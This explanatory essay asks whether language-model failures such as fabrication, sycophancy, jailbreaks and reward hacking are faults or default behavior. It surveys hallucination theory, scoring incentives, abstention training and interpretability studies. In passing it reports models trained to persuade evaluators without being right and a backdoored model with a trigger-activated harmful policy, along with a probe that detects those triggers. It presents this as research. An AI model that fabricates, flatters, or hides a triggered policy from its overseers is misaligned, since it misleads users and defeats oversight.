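# AI failures as aberrations or as default behavior: fabrication, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking compared

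## What it means to call a failure an aberration or a default

Large language models learn patterns from enormous collections of text and use them to produce new text. Companies train these models further into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Assistants fail in several well-documented ways, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey of the field, lists four of them as "recurring failure modes". Fabrication, which most people call hallucination, is a confident false statement with no basis in what the model has learned or been given. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user, or praising them, beyond what the facts support. A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the example of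 a request for instructions for building weapons. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

People who study these failures disagree about how to describe them. Suppose an assistant tells a student that Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910, a made-up example from the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. (Eli Whitney invented it in 1793.) On one description, the answer is an aberration. The assistant normally reports what it has learned about American history, but this time something interfered, perhaps a faulty association or a check that did not fire, and repairing the fault would make its answers true again. On the other description, the answer is default behavior. The assistant produced a plausible continuation of the question, as it always does, and Edison is a plausible name to give when asked who invented something,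 so the answer counts as a failure only because the student wanted the truth.

The aberration framing treats a failure as a departure from how the system normally works, with a cause that someone can find and remove. The default framing treats a failure as a product of the system's ordinary operation. In this framing, the behavior counts as a failure only by a standard, such as truth or the user's interest, that differs from what the developers trained the system to optimize.

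Both framings appear in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, lists reliability problems under "Risks from malfunctions". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) calls false answers "a structural byproduct of deep learning" and compares them with optical illusions, which human vision produces when working normally. Some papers apply different framings to different failures. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes fabrication as structural and traces sycophancy to training on human preferences, but describes jailbreaks as a way for hostile users to override safety training.

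Someone who sees a failure as an aberration will search the model for the part that causes it. If they see it as default behavior, they will instead change what training rewards, or accept the failure rate and build checks around the model.

### How developers make an assistant

Development starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. CSET's *Why do AI systems misbehave?*, an explainer from a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses the phrase "to be or not to …" as an example. A model that confidently predicts "the" incurs a large penalty, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make "be" more likely next time. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of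 the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gave "be" a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 0.1; at 1%, it is about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a true sentence scores better than a false one only to the extent that people write it more often in that context.

Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue any text but, as CSET notes, struggles to refuse harmful requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check scores the answers, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Human ratings and automatic scores are both proxies, measurable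 quantities that stand in for what the designers want, such as a high rating for a helpful answer or a passed test for working software.

This history gives the word "default" three possible meanings. The base-model default is what the model does before anyone has shaped it into an assistant. The assistant default is what the finished assistant does when no special instruction, attack or outside filter intervenes. The training default is what an informed observer would expect the training process to produce.

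A behavior can be a default in one sense and not in another. Base models comply with harmful requests by default, but the finished assistant refuses them, and a jailbreak is an intervention that undoes the refusal. A behavior can also be a default of the assistant but not of the base model. CSET reports that in April 2026 the compounding effects of two post-training processes left OpenAI's GPT models oddly obsessed with goblins. Pre-training had not produced the obsession, and hardly anyone would have forecast it. In an experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. This was a training default, because the score depended on what the evaluators believed and an observer could have predicted the result from the scoring rule alone.

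### Whether software can malfunction

Philosophers of technology worked on a version of this dispute before language models became common. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two ways a device can go wrong. It dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions when it can do its job but also has an unwanted side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats enough to burn the photographer.

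For Floridi and colleagues, a side effect is a misfunction only if it is avoidable, meaning that an alternative about as useful is available without extraordinary effort. A gas oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, because other ovens cook just as well without doing so. Car exhaust has been a regrettable feature rather than a misfunction, because burning fuel produces it, but that may change as clean vehicles spread. By this measure, the Edison answer becomes more of a misfunction with every comparable assistant that answers history questions as well and fabricates less.

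All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can be worse at its job than the others unless the hardware fails. If a programmer means to multiply x by y but types x + y by mistake, every copy will add the two numbers correctly. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the copies do not malfunction and that the error belongs to the designer. They allow that a whole type of software can misfunction, but only in the loose sense that it has a side effect which some possible program doing the same job would not have.

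Copies of a language model share the same weights, so the argument suggests that in the Edison case the model ran correctly and its design was at fault. But nobody designed that answer the way a programmer types a plus sign. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks.

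The argument is questionable even for ordinary programs. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, say it assumes that engineers have complete control over a machine's behavior and that software is a self-contained unit, and they reject both assumptions. Software has grown too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and running it now involves many other programs and people, so its performance can get worse without a hardware failure or a design error. Their summary of the article says that in such cases, questions about what failed and why often have no single clear answer.

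The same event can be ordinary operation for a model and a fault in the product built around it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents four incidents of fabrication by an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks with software tools, in everyday use. In all four, according to the paper, the model "behaved exactly as trained" and wrote a fluent continuation of the text it had. The surrounding system had supplied bad text: error logs that had leaked into a cache, old alerts that remained in the chat history, and summaries from other days that weren't labeled with their source. The paper therefore recommends repairs to the system, such as removing alerts and labeling sources. Four incidents from one system cannot establish much about fabrication in general.

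*LLMs don't hallucinate* (2024), an essay from the software consultancy Scott Logic, argues that calling something a malfunction requires evidence. A die that rolls six sixes in a row has done nothing abnormal, because nothing in a die prevents that result. A picture falling off the wall is abnormal, because the hook normally transfers the picture's weight to the wall. If the picture falls, the nail was bent or the string missed the hook. Anyone who calls a false answer abnormal is therefore claiming that some mechanism normally prevents false answers and that some unusual condition defeated it.

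That seems a fair demand. Scott Logic then claims that language models contain no such mechanism, because their training aims at plausible words, not truth, and concludes that research into the causes of hallucination is "wholly in vain". This conclusion does not follow. A training objective determines which outputs score well, but it leaves open what mechanisms the network develops to produce them. A network might well predict text about history better if it kept track of which facts it had learned, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

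Astral Codex Ten also defends a default framing, but holds the opposite view of what happens inside the model. It argues that training rewards guessing, but that a model shows internal activity related to deception while fabricating. The two essays agree about what training favors and disagree about whether a false answer looks different internally from a true one.

### Two questions and four combinations

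That disagreement is possible because the dispute over framings contains two separate questions. One is whether the failure has a separable mechanism, meaning a part or pattern of internal activity that produces it and that engineers can change without changing ordinary performance. The other is whether the behavior departs from what training selects for. In an invented example that covers each combination of answers, a railway company trains a chatbot on customers' ratings of its replies.

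| | Departs from what training selects for | Is what training selects for |
|---|---|---|
| **Separable mechanism** | A copying error corrupts a few of the chatbot's weights, and it starts to quote fares in the wrong currency. Customers always marked such answers down. Restoring the weights cures it. | Customers rate apologies highly, so training builds a pattern of activity that adds an apology to every reply, deserved or not. Deleting the pattern removes the apologies and nothing else. |
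| **No separable mechanism** | The chatbot gives wrong connections for February 29, a date that never came up in training. The same date arithmetic serves every other day of the year, so no faulty part exists to remove. | Customers prefer definite answers. When one of them asks why a train is late, the chatbot names signal failure, the commonest cause, whether or not it has any information. The same machinery produces its correct answers. |

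The aberration framing fully fits the wrong-currency error, and the default framing fully fits the signal-failure answer. The apologies and the leap-day error show why the questions should be asked separately. An engineer can delete the apologies right away, but they will probably come back if the company keeps training on the same ratings. There is nothing to delete for the leap-day error, but a few hundred examples with the right date would fix it without any change to the scoring. The signal-failure answer is the hardest to fix because it requires a different score, and one that rewards "I don't know" may leave the company with fewer satisfied customers.

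Real cases will not always fit neatly into one column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that location had earned the same reward, so training had selected for both, although the designers intended only one. Whether the failure departs from what training selected for therefore depends on how one describes what was selected. The boundary between the rows is not sharp either, because a change to a model can damage ordinary performance a little or a lot.

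### Looking inside a model

Evidence about separable mechanisms comes mostly from four techniques. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these activations. For example, a researcher might train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, using activations from a thousand of each. A probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a separate weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

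A direction is a pattern across the activations that tracks a concept or behavior. The most common way to find one is to average the activations over examples with that concept or behavior, then subtract the average over examples without it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, the model continues from *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. A researcher who steers along a supposed "flattery" direction expects more flattery with a positive α and less with a negative one.

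Ablation switches off a component of a network. A researcher can ablate a whole unit by setting its output to zero, or ablate a direction by removing only the part of the activations that lies along it. Ablating a direction *w* from activations *h* leaves *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. If there were only two activations, 3 and 4, and the direction involved only the first, ablation would leave 0 and 4. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and a direction usually involves many of them, but the arithmetic is the same. Steering and ablation can provide evidence about causes because they change the activations, while a probe only reads them.

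### Five tests

The signal test is whether anything inside the model distinguishes a failure from a success that looks the same from outside, such as an invented date from a remembered one, or false agreement from sincere agreement. Some researchers report separate directions in a model's activations for the two kinds of agreement. The compared outputs need to look alike because a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property being tested. If the false statements in a study are also about more obscure people, the probe may be detecting obscurity rather than falsehood.

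A more basic weakness of probes is that they can succeed on meaningless labels. Barez and colleagues recount how Hewitt and Liang showed this in 2019 with control tasks, in which the researcher assigns labels at random and trains a probe to predict them. A flexible probe can learn many of these labels, although they correspond to nothing in the model. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed reporting selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe that gets 90% on true and false statements and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so the 90% means very little.

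Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, and later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues describe a successful probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switched on. They built a direction from prompts unrelated to the trigger, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. Activity along this direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Their explanation is that the two kinds of input differed so much inside the model that many directions would have separated them. The direction is therefore useful for detecting triggered inputs but does little to explain how the harmful policy works. A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent, since it may be present in a form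 the probe cannot read.

The removal test gives more direct evidence on separability. Researchers ablate the supposed mechanism, or steer against it, and check whether the failure disappears while ordinary performance holds steady. A clean result shows that the component contributes to the failure and that the model can do its usual work without it. A negative result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may carry the same information along several pathways, so that a backup hides the effect of removal. Removal can also leave traces of the target behind or damage neighboring components. If the failure disappears but ordinary performance collapses too, either the two share mechanisms or the researchers removed too much. In practice, researchers measure ordinary performance on only a handful of benchmarks. Even a clean removal is not evidence about training, as the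 chatbot's apologies illustrate.

The transfer test checks whether a direction found in one domain also works in others, such as whether a direction found with trivia questions also predicts false answers about medicine and law. If it does, that suggests a general mechanism instead of a quirk of one data set. Researchers need this test because steering directions are often brittle, and one that works for a particular task or model may not work for the next. A failure to transfer doesn't show that fabrication is default behavior, because a model could have one separable mechanism for fabricated citations and another for fabricated dates, and neither would transfer. Success can also mislead if the old and new domains share an incidental feature, such as a style of question.

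The base-model test concerns where a failure comes from. If the base model already shows the failure, post-training did not create it, though it may have made it better or worse. If only the finished assistant shows it, the likely cause is the examples, ratings or automatic scores used in post-training. A base model has no settled role as an assistant, so a researcher has to set up the text so that its natural continuation is an assistant's reply, and a different setup may give a different result. Comparing the two models' internals is harder still. According to Barez and colleagues, methods that look for patterns present only in the later model produce false positives, partly because training can rotate an existing direction so that an old feature looks new. Neither outcome of the base-model test settles where a failure belongs in the grid, because pre-training can build separable mechanisms,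 and a failure that first appears in post-training may be what the ratings selected for.

The prediction test, applied to training, is whether we can predict how often a failure occurs from the ordinary objective, with no added fault. For example, a fair die rolls six sixes in a row once in 46,656 attempts on average, so a die that does so at about that rate needs no further explanation, but one that does so ten times as often is probably loaded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attempt such a calculation for fabrication, arguing that training and evaluation reward guessing.

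A numerical prediction made in advance is much stronger evidence than saying afterwards that training "would" produce some failure, which people can say of nearly any failure. Many theoretical results also give only a minimum rate. If the theory requires at least 5% false answers and the model gives 20%, the training objective accounts for some of the failures and something else may account for the rest. Even a perfect match would not show how the model produces the failures. The mechanism could be one that engineers can isolate and switch off, or one that also produces every correct answer.

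## Fabrication as guessing that training and scoring reward

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. They asked three times, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. A model that had stored one wrong date would probably have repeated it, so the different answers suggest that DeepSeek-V3 was picking from many plausible dates.

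Kalai and his three co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that a model can give such an answer without malfunctioning. Pre-training would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true, and post-training leaves many of them in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

### From sorting statements to producing them

The argument about pre-training compares producing statements with sorting them. In the sorting task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and each must be labeled as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this because it gives every statement a probability. A statement is labeled valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and an error otherwise.

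The theorem sets a minimum for how often a base model produces falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also close to zero, a model that missorts 10% of the pile will produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

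The proof follows from the two ways sorting can go wrong. The model may accept a falsehood by giving it a probability above the cutoff, and it will then produce that falsehood at least that often. Or it may reject a true statement by giving it too low a probability. Suppose such true statements make up 30% of the training text. A well-calibrated model then also produces low-probability statements about 30% of the time. Most of these are false, because each true one has a probability of at most 1/|E| and falsehoods far outnumber true statements. The factor of 2 appears because true statements and falsehoods each make up half of the pile.

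The argument depends on base models being well calibrated, which their training gives reason to expect. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number would lower its training penalty, so training should remove such a simple mismatch. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this expectation. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well.

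The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. This makes the model's task easier than it is in practice, since real text contains many falsehoods and models repeat some of them. The theorem further assumes that the questions people ask resemble those in the training text. It doesn't depend on the network's architecture or require the model to predict one word at a time.

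### Facts that appear only once

The theorem gives a concrete number when facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, so a model that has never read the date cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often this will happen. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. They use the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, in the same way to estimate how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared there.

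Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, so about one birthday question in five will concern a person whose birthday the model never read. A calibrated model answers such questions with a date about as often as the training text does, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. We should therefore expect the base model to fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The errors need not involve the people whose birthdays appeared once, because the model could have memorized those dates.

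The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the singleton rate and *N* for the number of training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections lower the estimate by about 2 percentage points, to a minimum error rate of 18%. With only a million examples, they lower it by more than 12 points, to a minimum below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so for large data sets no guaranteed minimum could be much higher than the estimate. Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved a similar limit, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for models that receive no questions and cannot answer "I don't know".

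This result does not fully predict how often a particular model will fail. The theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording, but facts on the web are worded in many ways, which makes singletons hard to count. The paper does not compare the number of singletons in any real training set with a model's error rate. It does show that ordinary training is enough to produce fabrication.

Models also give false answers for reasons other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for the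 task. If so, a better model can fix this error without new facts.

The theorem also doesn't make fabrication inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never fabricate. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a program would be badly calibrated as a model of human text. Post-training could in principle move an assistant in the same direction, so the question is why it hasn't gone further.

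### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know". A model with a 1% chance of being right averages 0.01 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, whatever the model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a rubric, and may still score "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains a fabrication.

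A developer who compares two equally knowledgeable models on these tests will thus prefer the one that always guesses. The authors think adding a special test for fabrication won't change much as long as the tests that decide a model's reputation reward guessing. This argument is about incentives inside companies, and the paper has no direct evidence of how developers weigh the scores.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *c* then expects

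*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only if *c* is above *t*. Take a threshold of 75%, for which the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Under ordinary scoring the 60% guess would have been worth 0.6 points.

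Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once had them. The new part is stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question, which lets one model adapt to each test. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better on some tests and a bold one on others, so no single model can be best on all of them unless it is always right.

### Shameless guesses and indifference to truth

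Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar view. In school he guessed on multiple-choice tests, but he was too embarrassed to write "John Smith" when asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, even though a common name has a better chance of being right than a blank. A language model has no such restraint, so it guesses, and Alexander wants to call these answers "shameless guesses" instead of hallucinations. He also argues that because a model starts its training by making everything up, we need to explain why it ever stops rather than why it does it.

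His claim that training doesn't punish wrong guesses is truer of the tests than of pre-training, which penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. If Edison is the answer to 10% of questions about American inventors, a base model that knows nothing more does best by giving Edison a probability of 10%. But the software then draws one answer from the model's probabilities and shows it to the reader as a statement, without the 10%. Pre-training can therefore produce confident-sounding falsehoods without rewarding overconfidence.

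In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a language model produces text that resembles human writing and has no concern for truth. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. By this definition, a model's true statements are bullshit as much as its false ones. Alexander's student is trying to get the answer right, but on their account the model isn't. They consider "hallucination" misleading because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. The forum post *A quick remark on so-called hallucinations in LLMs* similarly calls it "incidental" when something in a model's response is true.

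This is the most general form of the default framing, and it is partly right, since the same procedure generates both true and false answers. But a property that every output shares cannot explain why some models fabricate much more than others. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Its main score is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones and 100 when it gets everything right, and there is no penalty for abstaining. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, Artificial Analysis ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54.

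The scores also give a rough idea of current fabrication rates. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, answers 68% correctly and has a main score of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong and abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a main score of 54 and is not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which gets 66% right, so it gets at most about 12% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more false ones. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so rates in everyday use will differ.

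The same separation appeared at the launch, when Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led because it gave few wrong answers, although xAI's Grok 4 gave the most right ones. How much a model knows and how readily it answers without knowing are different traits, and calling every output bullshit leaves out the second. Hicks and colleagues could fairly reply that their claim is about what a model aims at, which no error rate can refute. But this limits what follows from the claim, because a system with no concern for truth may still reliably give true answers and abstain when its answer would probably be false.

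### What a false answer is false about

If every output is a hallucination, the word no longer distinguishes anything. A usable definition has to specify what an answer is compared with, because that can change whether the answer counts as a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would call it correct.

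Liu and colleagues ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference (such as a document, a database or the state of a web page), how much of it the model can see, and a rule for conflicts, such as letting the document override general knowledge. An answer is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference and rule. For example, if a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion, a summary that gives the right figure but says the company beat expectations is a hallucination.

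Their definition is hard to apply to the birthday. Under the formal wording, 3 July is a hallucination because the claim is false. But Liu and colleagues also say they mean to cover only mistaken pictures of the world. They distinguish these from "incentive errors", in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. If Kalai and colleagues are right, much of what people call hallucination consists of incentive errors. We can't tell from the answer "3 July" which kind of error occurred, so the definition specifies what to compare the answer with but doesn't identify what caused it.

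They also object that abstaining only partly solves the problem. An agent whose picture of a web page leaves out the Submit button can avoid a false statement by reporting that it is unsure how to continue, but the form remains unsent. Kalai and colleagues would probably agree, since their proposal is meant to reduce confident falsehoods, not to supply missing knowledge.

### Training that gives credit for abstaining

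If scoring sustains fabrication, changing the score during training should reduce it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TruthRL* on two small open models. The model produced a group of answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. One version of the score gave +1 to a right answer and −1 to anything else, including an abstention. The other gave an abstention 0 instead, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. The results below are averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without documents to consult.

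| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained with no credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Trained with abstaining scored at 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Trained with no credit for abstaining | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained with abstaining scored at 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

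Training with the ordinary score made both Llama and Qwen more accurate, but they also fabricated more because they stopped abstaining. Changing only the score for abstaining cut wrong answers by two thirds or more compared with the ordinary score, but it also reduced right answers by about 6 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. The tradeoff was better in some cases when the models could consult retrieved documents. On the CRAG benchmark, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% before training to 19.4% after it, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

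Fabrication rose and fell with the training score, which is good evidence that it is default behavior, at least as far as training is concerned. The evidence also counts against the idea that models cannot tell what they know. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, with a score that favored expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a science test. It abstained mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A model can only abstain selectively if something inside it varies with whether it knows the answer, and researchers have looked for the circuits responsible.

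Other trials show that the method can easily go wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, the model Qwen-3-4B answered "I don't know" to 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward led a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, to abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed because the model so seldom tried "I don't know" that there were almost no abstentions to reward.

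*KARL* (2026) describes how a model comes to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions score best in those groups, so training pushes the model toward abstaining before it has found many right answers. Once all the answers in a group are abstentions, they get the same score and the model has nothing left to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes the problem mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues. Training may fail to reach the best behavior even when the score ranks that behavior highest.

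Their exact proposal, with the threshold stated in the question, failed when Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first used it for training in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a small Qwen model mathematics problems with randomly chosen thresholds and the matching penalties. The model abstained more than before, but about equally often at every threshold, even at zero, where it should always have guessed. Training worked better when the model had to state its confidence *p* along with its answer, and the reward was 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. This rule gives the highest expected reward when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 points if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. After training on mathematics alone,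 the Qwen model's stated confidence on factual questions was about as well calibrated as that of much larger models such as Grok-4, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the first failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. In a group with two abstentions and two wrong answers, a penalty of 3 puts the scores 1.5 above and below the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.5 gives +1 and −1. A penalty of 9 puts them 4.5 above and below, and dividing by 4.5 gives the same result. The model therefore receives the same training signal at a threshold of 75% as at 90%. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the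 size of the penalty almost never affected the training signal.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on, because these would otherwise have outweighed everything else. A single model with 4 billion parameters then learned to follow the threshold. As they raised it from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When the threshold was zero and the model had to answer everything, it got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model with ordinary training.

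The shortfall was largest on questions like the one about Kalai's birthday. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, even a larger model with 30 billion parameters could answer only about 8% of the questions correctly. After the new training, that model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer averaged 36.8 percentage points below the requested level, hardly better than the 37.2 points with ordinary training. But its total score, which penalizes wrong answers, improved considerably. The model probably learned to answer fewer of these questions but not to pick out the ones it would get right.

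## How an assistant decides whether to answer

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation. Haiku continued the text as a base model would, writing that Batkin plays pickleball. When the researchers put the same question to Haiku in a user's message, it apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

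The pickleball answer is the kind of guess that Kalai and colleagues expect from pre-training. The apology needs a separate explanation, and in 2025 the Anthropic team traced it to a group of connected features inside Haiku. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to one kind of input, such as sports or unfamiliar names. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by adding up a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands.

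### The known-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku has a set of "can't answer" features that push its reply toward an apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation with a user activate them, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this push. When Haiku is asked which sport Batkin plays, sports features push toward naming a sport, but the push toward an apology is stronger.

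Haiku answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. His name activates features for familiar people and for questions with known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers tested this account by changing the features while Haiku ran. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

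The circuit can also fail without anyone interfering. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had activated some of the familiar-name features, though less strongly than Jordan's, and these kept Haiku from declining even though it apparently could not recall any of his papers. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined.

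Haiku's "can't answer" features normally prevent false answers, but a familiar name with no matching fact can override them. This is the best mechanistic case for calling fabrication an aberration, and it contradicts Scott Logic's essay, which denied that language models contain any such mechanism.

However, the inhibition that stopped the false answer about Karpathy also acted on some of the features that let Haiku answer about Jordan. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the explanation.

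### A signal that exists before the assistant

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an item known if a model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

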